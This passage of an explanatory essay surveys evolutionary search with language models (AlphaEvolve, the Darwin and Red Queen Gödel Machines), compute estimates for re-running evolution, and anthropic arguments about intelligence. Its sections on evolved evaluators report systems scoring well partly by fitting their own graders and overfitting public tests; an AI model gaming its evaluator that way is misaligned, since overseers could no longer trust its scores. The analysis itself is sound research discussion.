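AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications when training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. This sped up the operation by 23% and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days instead of the months engineers would have needed. An AI system therefore sped up the training of its own successors, but only slightly, since halving the training time would take about 70 improvements of 1%.

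A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many more uses. Engineers now regularly use the system in designing Google's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. It cut errors by 30% in a program that corrects DNA sequences, and raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used AlphaEvolve in theoretical computer science to find structures that help prove certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to a way of computing on encrypted data. Google began selling access to AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and more generally in July 2026, according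 to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

Most of these figures come from the company that sells the system, which can be expected to report its successes. Still, engineers rely on the method for chips and data centres, so it is no longer limited to the toy problems that genetic programming researchers complained about in 2013. In every case, the method improved a particular piece of software or found a particular mathematical object, and people had chosen the problem and could measure the result.

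### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model plus ordinary code that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. An agent can edit this code. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody knows how to prove this for realistic changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes helped instead of requiring a proof.

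The first agent was a simple one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few offspring. The parent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The copy joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

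Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The evolved agents could view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by comparing it with two altered versions. In the first, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in the agents didn't lead to better modifications. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off. The second kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, so a bad change made later progress harder. The full method beat both versions on both benchmarks. The ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent included two that scored lower than their parents. Avida's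 programs also sometimes got worse before they got better.

The improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%, so the changes weren't just tricks that suited one model. But the scores used to guide the search were too high. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, compared with 30.7% on the full benchmark. This often happens when picking the highest of many noisy scores, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck.

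A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the result was still behind the best commercial agents of the time. Later versions try to choose parents better. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants:

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \frac{S}{S+F}$$

Here $S$ and $F$ are the total successes and failures of agent $a$ and all its descendants. Suppose one agent passes 6 tests out of 10 and its descendants pass 9 out of 30. Its CMP is 15/40, or 0.375. Another agent passes 4 out of 10, but its descendants pass 20 out of 30, so its CMP is 24/40, or 0.6. By this measure the second agent is the better parent, even though it passes fewer tests itself.

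### Evolving the evaluator as well

All of these systems use a fixed test, which eventually stops being informative. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator evolve too. The name refers to biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

The search runs in stages. In each stage, one fixed evaluator, such as a code reviewer, grades every agent's work. Meanwhile, the system evolves rival evaluators and tests them on examples with known answers, such as patches that have already been accepted or rejected. If a rival has done better on those examples by the end of the stage, it replaces the current evaluator. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, since grades from different evaluators can't be compared. The known answers stop the agents and evaluators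 from drifting together until bad work gets high grades.

To allow for luck, the system ranks candidates by a cautious estimate of their success rate. After $S$ successes and $F$ failures, this is a low percentile, usually the 5th, of the distribution

$$\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)$$

An agent that has passed all three of its tests scores about 0.47. One that has passed 80 out of 100 scores about 0.73, so it ranks higher.

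Iacob and colleagues ran the method with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. They compared it with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine whose evaluator stayed fixed. These are the shares of held-out tasks that each solved, by how much reasoning the model could do:

| Reasoning effort | Astra in a basic agent | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
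| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The evolved agent did best in every row, and its scores are among the strongest for this kind of search in late 2026. The search with a fixed evaluator reached a similar level for the same amount of computation but then never found a better coder, while the other search kept improving. But the evolved agent's advantage over the basic agent shrank from 13 percentage points at low effort to less than 3 at high effort, so the model could get much of the same benefit by thinking for longer. The evolved agents' scores are all whole multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test had only 28 tasks. If so, the gap between 75.0% and 82.1% is two tasks.

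The method could be more valuable where no automatic test exists. Iacob and colleagues evolved two kinds of agent together, one that writes scientific papers and one that reviews them. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the resulting writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for a writer evolved with a fixed reviewer. No people judged the papers, and one of the four reviewers came from the same evolutionary run. The strictest reviewer accepted only 5%.

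On Olympiad-level proofs, the evolved prover got a slightly higher average grade than a human-designed pipeline (4.33 out of 7 against 4.07), but it earned full marks less often (48.3% of the time against 55%). Its advantage in average grade disappeared without the grader from its own run. So an evolved evaluator can keep a search going, but some of the progress may come from learning to score well with that evaluator.

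The group did correct one bias of this sort. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. When a reviewer was replaced, the system collected the AI papers it had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was about equally strict with both, though less accurate overall. Lenat had to find and fix Eurisko's cheating rule by hand. This method is a step towards automating such repairs, but people still had to know which bias to look for.

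### How much the evolution contributes

A good result from an evolutionary system doesn't show that evolution was responsible, because the language model might have found the answer without it. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported faster quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. The improvements reached a factor of 290, according to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026). *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) attributes the results to teams of AI agents and computer-checked proofs, so they are not clear evidence for evolutionary search, although Sergey Shirobokov had also worked on AlphaEvolve.

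An alternative to evolution that can work well is to ask the model many times and keep the best reply. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an open model fixed 15.9% of the faults in a smaller version of SWE-bench with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each fault, all made without using the results of the others, at least one attempt was correct for 56% of the faults.

Selection helps when a solution needs several improvements that the model is unlikely to make all at once. Suppose a solution needs five improvements, each of which raises the score, and a reply has a 10% chance of making any particular one. If the replies are independent, one of them has to contain all five, which takes about 100,000 tries. If the search keeps each improvement and looks for the next, it takes about 50. But if a better model has a 60% chance of making each improvement, about one reply in 13 contains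 all five, and building them up one by one saves only a few tries. So on a problem of fixed difficulty, evolution matters less as models improve. It matters most on problems slightly beyond what the model can solve in one reply.

Novikov and colleagues tested whether inheritance helps by running a version of AlphaEvolve that always gave the model the original program instead of earlier successes. With the same computing budget, this version did clearly worse both at finding matrix multiplication methods and on the sphere problem. This is good evidence that inheritance helped, though on only two tasks. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment because, as *TurboEvolve* (2026) points out, no public implementation of AlphaEvolve allows reruns at matched cost. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat two rivals on six of nine problems with equal budgets, but all three systems were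 evolutionary, so the comparison doesn't show whether inheritance helps.

Gideoni and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, testing evolutionary systems against two simpler methods. The first takes independent samples from the model and keeps the best. The second works in generations and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. All methods had the same budget, $20 per problem in mathematics. The table shows how often each simple method did at least as well as an evolutionary system.

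| Tasks | Evolutionary system | Independent samples | Generations without selection by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 optimization contests | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine learning contests | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

Independent sampling won easily on the optimization contests but lost badly on the machine learning ones, where revising earlier work apparently matters. The method with generations was competitive throughout. Gideoni and colleagues accept that it is a form of evolution because it still has a population and inheritance. It doesn't favor better parents, but this mostly didn't seem to hurt its results, which counts against the view that selection is responsible for most of the invention.

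One reason for caution about this result is that ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each mathematical problem, because runs are expensive. Another is that on the sphere problem all three methods placed only 402 to 438 spheres, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so a long search may need the more elaborate methods. Gideoni and colleagues doubt this, citing a 2026 study by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple evolutionary loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical statements, in experiments costing hundreds of dollars each.

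They also found that human preparation mattered more than the choice of search method. ShinkaEvolve found the best known arrangement of circles in a square in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the program could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, a gain roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

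Pelleriti and colleagues analyzed 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve. Most edits adjusted numerical settings, but edits that changed a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. The researchers then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their settings with a standard optimizer limited to 24 tries. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the run's final result. In one of them, tuning reached 0.886, while evolution had reached 0.521. On these problems, the useful inventing seems to happen early, and much of the later evolution is an inefficient way of adjusting numbers.

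### What people still supply

Every one of these systems needs a score that a computer can calculate. Novikov and colleagues call this AlphaEvolve's main limitation, since it rules out problems that require experiments by hand. Brown had hoped for an almost automatic way to turn a specification into a fitness function, and that step is still the weakest part of his scheme. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months discovering the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Often they didn't know what they had left out until they saw its output. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which the mathematician Terence Tao co-wrote, likewise treats the evaluator as something the user typically provides.

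A computable score can also mislead. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from optimization contests on private tests not used in the search. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their public scores rose but their real performance didn't. In one contest, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another system gained 1,606.

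The gains also tend to stop before the run ends. Pelleriti and colleagues gave each run 100 rounds, and in the contests the typical run found its best program about halfway through. That program was usually only four to six generations removed from the starting program, so most of the work went into branches that didn't lead to it. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, and in nearly every run this share grew with time. A language model's changes are more sensible than random mutations, which are mostly useless, but it tends to repeat itself in a way that random mutation does not. Better records of what the search has already tried might reduce this repetition.

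Wu, Xu and colleagues surveyed this work in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (September 2026). They conclude that systems can retain useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes. The second finding matters more for this debate because Yudkowsky wanted this ability in a seed AI and Leitl wanted it in an evolving mutation function. But nobody has yet shown self-improvement that is unrestricted or that reliably accelerates. Wu, Xu and colleagues also warn that repeated optimization isn't enough to count as recursive improvement, and they name the quality of feedback and independent testing among the main constraints.

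Most of these loops also leave the language model unchanged. The Darwin and Red Queen machines rewrite the code around a model whose weights stay fixed, so the model limits what they can achieve. But Novikov and colleagues mention work by Anja Surina and others that keeps training the model by reinforcement learning while evolution runs, and AlphaEvolve has made Gemini's training slightly faster. In both cases gradient descent still changes the weights. Zhang and colleagues would like their agents to rewrite their own training code and use it to produce new models. They left this for future work because training one model takes a lot of computation, and an evolutionary search would have to train many.

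## How much computation evolution would need

An evolutionary search has to run its candidates to compare them, so it needs far more computing power than a single finished system. In 1998 many people expected faster hardware to provide that power. If computing power was going to be cheap and programmers weren't going to get much better, it made sense to use computers to search for the program.

Bostrom gave some of the numbers behind this optimism. Processor speed was doubling every 18 months, or every 12 according to the latest data. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second. He estimated that the human brain performs between $10^{14}$ and $10^{17}$, and expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher between 2015 and 2024. The forecast held up well. Japan's K computer reached about $10^{16}$ by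 2012, and its replacement, Fugaku, reached about $4 \times 10^{17}$ by 2020.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was even more optimistic. He wrote in the online magazine Edge that the largest nervous systems on Earth had doubled in mass about every 15 million years, and that machines were growing more complex 10 million times as fast.

But these comparisons only cover the computer needed to run one brain. Evolving a brain requires running a huge number of them for long enough to see which ones do well.

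Leitl had doubts about the hardware trend. In October 2000 he wrote that chip makers would need molecular circuits to keep packing in more components at the same rate after about 2014. More components didn't automatically make a computer faster, either. He complained that his Linux machine responded more slowly than his computers from 1986 and 1988. In January 2002 he told another subscriber that results on standard speed tests weren't keeping up with Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity. He thought both hardware and software would have to change dramatically.

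Leitl did think designers could get much more out of ordinary silicon by doing more arithmetic in parallel and putting memory on the same chip as the processor, but he believed the state of software prevented this. That is a problem for the argument from hardware trends, because faster chips can't get around the software problem if new software has to come first. Computing power kept growing without molecular circuits, largely through the kind of parallel design Leitl described, and neural network training was the software that made the best use of it.

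### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the relevant part of evolution in one year. They counted only the evolution of nervous systems, which began less than a billion years ago, and left out most of the history of life. For example, they didn't count the evolution of the chemistry that powers cells, because computers run on electricity.

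To score a candidate brain, a program plausibly has to simulate how that brain develops, learns and behaves. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons instead of animals. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time. A fruit fly has about $10^5$ neurons, and many smaller insects have only a few thousand, but to be on the safe side they assumed $10^5$ for every insect. That gives $10^{24}$ neurons. They multiplied this by ten to cover other animals, such as birds, reptiles, mammals and small crustaceans, for a total of $10^{25}$. Humans add very little to this total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million people, with less than a ten-millionth of all those neurons.

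The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of the neuron's activity. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer also has to run a billion times faster than life:

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times 1{,}000 = 10^{37}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

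An electrically realistic model of a neuron takes about 1.2 million FLOP per second, compared with 1,000 for the simple model. The most detailed kind takes up to 10,000 times as much as the realistic one, which raises the estimate to about $10^{44}$. Models that treat groups of neurons together can take as little as a thousandth of the computation the simple model needs.

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP per second. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times lower than those inputs imply. Their least computationally demanding model takes about one FLOP per second for each neuron, which gives $10^{34}$ FLOP per second.

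The K computer, then the fastest in the world, ran at $10^{16}$ FLOPS, and ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that rate would multiply the K computer's power by a little under $10^{15}$, bringing it almost to the lowest published figure. Reaching $10^{34}$ would take about 120 years, and $10^{44}$ nearly 190. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of Moore's law wouldn't be enough, and that more machines, specialised chips or longer runs would add only a few factors of ten.

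They counted neurons generously, but their estimate could still be too low because it starts with nervous systems. They mention Eric Baum's argument that some of the progress relevant to AI came earlier, because the way genomes are organised is itself a valuable representation for evolution to work on. This matters for Leitl's plan to evolve the mutation function first, because in nature much of that work happened before there were any neurons. If a computer has to repeat it, simulating the billion years of nervous systems would be only part of the computation needed. Between $4 \times 10^{30}$ and $6 \times 10^{30}$ bacteria and similar single-celled organisms are alive today, so counting them would add an enormous number of trials, although each would take much less computation to simulate than an animal.

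### The evolution anchor

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a report on when people would be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six biological comparisons, called anchors, to guess how much computation the training would need, and the evolution anchor is the largest of them.

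Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out how Cotra arrived at it. The first neurons appeared about a billion years ago, which Cotra rounded to $10^{16}$ seconds. Humans and other large animals have been rare for nearly all of that time, so the typical ancestor was tiny. Cotra assumed that it did about as much computation as a nematode worm, $10^4$ FLOP per second, and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any moment:

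$$10^{16} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{21} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Cotra's figure is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's figures are speeds that a computer would have to keep up for a year. A year has about $3 \times 10^7$ seconds, so their calculation with simple neurons comes to about $3 \times 10^{44}$ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times Cotra's figure. Nearly all of the difference comes from how much computation they assign to the animals alive at any one time.

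Cotra treats the anchor of $10^{41}$ FLOP as a soft upper limit, not a prediction of how much computation anyone will use, because she assumes that the methods people invent will be at least as efficient as natural selection. She gives it a weight of only 10% in her forecast. The anchor is better evidence that some method will become feasible if computing power keeps growing for long enough, than that the method will be evolution.

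### The gap in 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations in training, including some that advanced the state of the art. This count includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

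Cotra's figure is $10^{15}$ times as large, or about 50 doublings. A computer that could complete one of these training runs in a minute would need 1.9 billion years to complete the evolution anchor's computation, about twice as long as neurons have existed.

The table converts both estimates to the same units and compares them with $10^{26}$.

| Estimate | FLOP per second for a one-year run | Total FLOP | Doublings above $10^{26}$ |
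|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, lowest published figure | $10^{31}$ | $3 \times 10^{38}$ | 42 |
| Same inputs, cheapest neuron model | $10^{34}$ | $3 \times 10^{41}$ | 51 |
| Same inputs, simple neuron model | $10^{37}$ | $3 \times 10^{44}$ | 61 |
| Same inputs, most detailed model | $10^{44}$ | $3 \times 10^{51}$ | 85 |
| Cotra | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | $10^{41}$ | 50 |

The largest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same discussion, guessed that the largest Claude models used about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and that a bigger one planned for 2027 might use $1.5 \times 10^{27}$. Even if the second guess is right, that amount would have to double about 46 times to match the estimate for evolution.

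Fifty doublings take 75 years at the 18 months per doubling that people often assumed in 1998, and a century at the slower rate that Shulman and Bostrom used. The world's total computing power is growing much faster than that, because companies are buying many more chips as well as better ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a gap of $10^{15}$ closes in about 36 years.

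The spending behind this can't keep growing for anywhere near that long. Anthropic's spending on computing is increasing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (You 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Six more years at that rate would take its annual spending past $160 trillion, more than the whole world economy produces. After that, growth would have to come mainly from better chips, as it did when Shulman and Bostrom were writing.

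Better algorithms could shorten the wait, though people disagree about how fast they are improving. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the change to well-tuned transformers, the core learning algorithm probably improved less than tenfold between 2018 and 2026, or about 30% a year. Both claims can be true because the second excludes several other kinds of improvement, such as training small models to imitate large ones. Adding 30% a year to the growth in computing capacity would shorten the wait from 36 years to about 28.

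However, progress in training language models may not reduce the computation needed to simulate worms evolving for a billion years. For the evolution anchor, Cotra separately assumed that the computation required halves every two years but falls at most about 100,000-fold, to $10^{36}$ FLOP by 2100. That would still be about 33 doublings above the training runs of 2026.

Faster computers would also help gradient training just as much, so they wouldn't reduce its advantage.

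### What a directed search could skip

Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, so someone trying to produce it could skip much of the evolutionary process. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. A lot of selection goes into the contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring, and evolution has no mechanism for predicting a mutation's effects from those of similar ones.

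Moravec made the same point about human inventors, whose foresight lets them take bigger steps than evolution can. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the critics Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, considered evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3%.

Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste could plausibly save many factors of ten, but couldn't say whether that meant 5, 10 or 25. These savings would reduce Cotra's $10^{41}$ FLOP by such different amounts that the requirement remains very uncertain. Saving 5 factors of ten leaves $10^{36}$ FLOP, which is far out of reach. Saving 10 leaves $10^{31}$, which might become affordable in a decade or two if growth stays fast. Saving 25 leaves $10^{16}$, which a single graphics chip from 2017 can do in under two minutes. Nobody has evolved a mind on one chip, so the last figure is too optimistic for any method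 people have tried.

A programmer can easily save some computation by leaving out parasites and by stopping a hopeless candidate after a fraction of a second instead of letting it live out its life. The most valuable saving would probably come from selecting directly for intelligence, using a series of tests that gradually get harder. But nobody knows how to write those tests for candidates that are still far from intelligent, and Clune doubted that anyone could. If he is right, a directed search may have to let a rich environment do the selecting, as nature did, and would then lose part of the saving.

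People would also have to choose the tests, the encoding and the mutations well, so a search $10^{15}$ times more efficient than natural evolution would depend heavily on its designers.

### The cost of bodies and environments

Both estimates count only the computation inside brains, but a simulation of evolution would also have to simulate animals' bodies and surroundings. Ahuja and Schmidt found that critics differed enormously over how much this would add. Nuño Sempere's rough figures are too small to change a total of $10^{41}$ FLOP, while the blogger meanderingmoose considered simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules, which would take about $10^{60}$ FLOP.

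A less detailed world could need much less computation. Cotra's animals use $10^{25}$ FLOP per second altogether, so adding $4 \times 10^{24}$ for their surroundings would make little difference to the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is nearly a trillion FLOP per second for every 10-by-10-metre plot, which is enough to simulate the plot fairly well. A modern graphics chip can do more than a hundred times as much.

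However, dividing the same $10^{41}$ FLOP among $10^{21}$ worms leaves only 4,000 FLOP per second for simulating each worm's body and everything it touches, which probably isn't enough for a realistic worm. If each worm needed $10^{11}$ FLOP per second, roughly what a modest graphics card provides, the total would rise to about $10^{48}$ FLOP. The computation required therefore depends heavily on whether the search must simulate each of the smallest animals in detail or could begin with fewer, larger ones.

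Ege Erdil tried to include the environment by estimating how much energy the Earth has received from the Sun and dividing it by the least energy that the laws of physics allow an operation to use. This gives a limit of about $10^{45}$ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought it unreasonable to assume perfect efficiency, so they used the efficiency of the human brain, which gives $6 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP, and then that of the whole body, which gives $2 \times 10^{40}$. Both results are slightly below Cotra's.

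The agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't settle the question. Their method measures how much computation the Sun's energy could have powered if brains or bodies had used all of it. Simulating the environment may take more, because a computer has to calculate how every part of a river moves, while a real river flows without any calculation. Ahuja and Schmidt found it hard to express an environment in FLOP for the same reason. They also tried to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence, but gave up after about 15 hours because they realised the answer would be a guess about what might be enough, no longer based on what evolution actually did.

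Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the best environment for evolving a mind would look much like Earth. A designed environment could select for abstract reasoning and general problem solving instead of fast instincts and sharp eyesight. Candidates might also need only a short test instead of a simulated lifetime, which could save more computation than simulating the environment would require. Using robots in the real world would avoid that simulation, but robots can't run faster than real time, so important steps in evolution might take millions of years.

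These additions and savings could partly cancel out. Earth may also have been lucky to evolve intelligence, in which case a repeat would need many attempts. Erdil estimated that correcting for this would multiply the computation needed by up to a million.

### What gradient training changes

In 1998 it wasn't obvious that gradient descent could avoid the need for this much computation. Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled poorly, because training time tended to increase dramatically with size. If that had remained true, evolution's need for computation would have been less of a disadvantage. But researchers found ways to train networks with billions of weights, which led to the models of 2026.

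A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP is much closer to the computation in one person's upbringing than to the computation in evolution. In a summary published by Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. Thirty years at that rate come to about $10^{24}$ FLOP. The training run therefore equals about 100 such lives, while the evolution anchor of $10^{41}$ FLOP equals about $10^{17}$. Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, but even his upper figure of $10^{21}$ FLOP per second, which he considers unlikely, puts one life at about $10^{30}$ FLOP, far below the evolution anchor.

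People therefore don't have to rerun evolution to get a system that can hold a conversation or write a program. This is strong evidence against treating $10^{41}$ FLOP as the amount of computation needed to produce intelligence. Yudkowsky went further and thought people should discard the biological anchors method entirely, because a change of approach can make the amount of computation the old approach needed irrelevant.

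There are two reasons not to conclude too much from it. None of the models Kaplan describes is a superintelligence, and nobody knows how much more computation one would take or whether current methods can produce one. The models also learned from human writing, so their training started from some of evolution's results. Gradient training shows that less computation can be enough when such data is available, but it doesn't show how little computation blind search could have used to reach the same point.

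Advocates of evolution can use the same shortcut. If gradient descent trains each candidate and evolution only chooses the architecture or the learning rule, gradient descent does most of the learning and the search does not have to repeat animal evolution. Ten thousand full training runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP each would take $10^{30}$ FLOP, or about 13 doublings more than a single run. At the current growth in computing capacity, that would mean a delay of roughly ten years, compared with 36 years for the evolution anchor. A search that tested most of its candidates at a small scale could take much less. This approach still needs the extra computation for running a population, which Yudkowsky complained about, but it avoids most of the computation needed to start from nothing.

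## Whether our own evolution shows that it can be repeated

Leitl and Clune relied on our own evolution as an existence proof, but it supports an evolved superintelligence only if evolution is likely to succeed again. A single success is always weak evidence of this, and here it's weaker than usual, because if evolution had failed to produce intelligent life, nobody would have existed to observe the failure.

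The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution can produce human intelligence mechanically, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Neither argument requires engineers to copy evolution's method. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilization.

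Shulman and Bostrom point out that this version needs a premise about the skill of engineers, and that evolutionary history can't provide evidence for it. Anyone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since good enough engineers could solve even problems that blind evolution almost never solves. Leitl's version needs a premise about computing power instead. Both versions assume that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky.

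Moravec's comparison with flight makes it easy to miss the assumption that our own evolution shows intelligence can evolve again. Flight evolved several times, and people could have existed on a planet where nothing flew. Human-level intelligence is known to have evolved only once, and we wouldn't exist to ask about it if it hadn't.

### Why every civilization finds that evolution succeeded

In the Avida experiments, the researchers could count the populations that failed as well as those that succeeded. Nobody has a similar count for planets. The only planet we have studied closely is one where intelligence evolved, and we could only have evolved on such a planet.

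Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Suppose animals evolve sonar on either 1% or 100% of the planets that have civilizations, and both possibilities seem equally likely beforehand. Finding sonar on Earth makes the second 100 times as likely as the first, because if sonar were rare we would probably live on a planet without it. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because every civilization would find that intelligence had evolved on its planet, even if that happened on only one planet in $10^{1000}$. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

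### One planet in ten or one in a trillion

Suppose that intelligence arises either on one suitable planet in ten or on one in a trillion, and that both hypotheses seem equally likely at first. If the universe has $10^{20}$ suitable planets, the first hypothesis predicts $10^{19}$ civilizations and the second predicts 100 million. Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence favours either hypothesis.

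Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers, called the reference class. If this class is everyone in an evolved civilization, then all its members find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever hypothesis is true. The observation is therefore equally likely under both, so the odds stay at one to one.

The self-indication assumption adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If civilizations are about the same size under both hypotheses, the easy one implies 100 billion times as many people, so the odds become 100 billion to one in its favour. Even if all our biological evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a million to one, the easy one would still be 100,000 times as likely.

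Shulman's slides give an example that makes this seem reasonable. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one random number if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. But our existence differs from this example, because people who don't get a call still exist and know that their phone didn't ring, while no one was there beforehand to learn whether they would exist.

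The assumption also has very odd consequences. Anyone who gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) apply a closely related rule to a woman who starts out open-minded about whether life arises on one suitable planet in ten, one in a million or far fewer. Without ever leaving a prison cell, she could conclude from her existence alone that the chance is above one in a thousand, and be 99.9% sure of it.

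Brewer and colleagues propose a compromise. They ask how likely it is that a particular observer exists and is also the one doing the reasoning. A larger population makes the first more likely and the second less likely, and the two effects cancel. What remains is the probability that anybody exists at all:

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Here $p$ is the chance that observers arise on a suitable planet and $N$ is the number of such planets. With $10^{20}$ planets, observers are practically certain to arise somewhere under both hypotheses, so our existence doesn't help us choose between them. With only a million planets, the chance is about one in a million under the hard hypothesis and still practically 1 under the easy one, so our existence is strong evidence for the easy one. Our existence is therefore evidence against values of $p$ far below $1/N$, but nobody knows $N$. If the universe is infinite, this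 reasoning can't rule out any value of $p$ above zero.

Shulman and Bostrom don't try to settle which assumption is right. People who accept the self-indication assumption have a strong argument that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. They can't conclude that it evolves quickly everywhere, because we live on an old planet and see no aliens. Anyone who doesn't accept the assumption needs other evidence, of a kind that the selection effect can't distort.

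### Crows, elephants and octopuses

Some of that evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors, but not that clever animals evolved on other branches of the tree of life.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems and can remember, communicate visually and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

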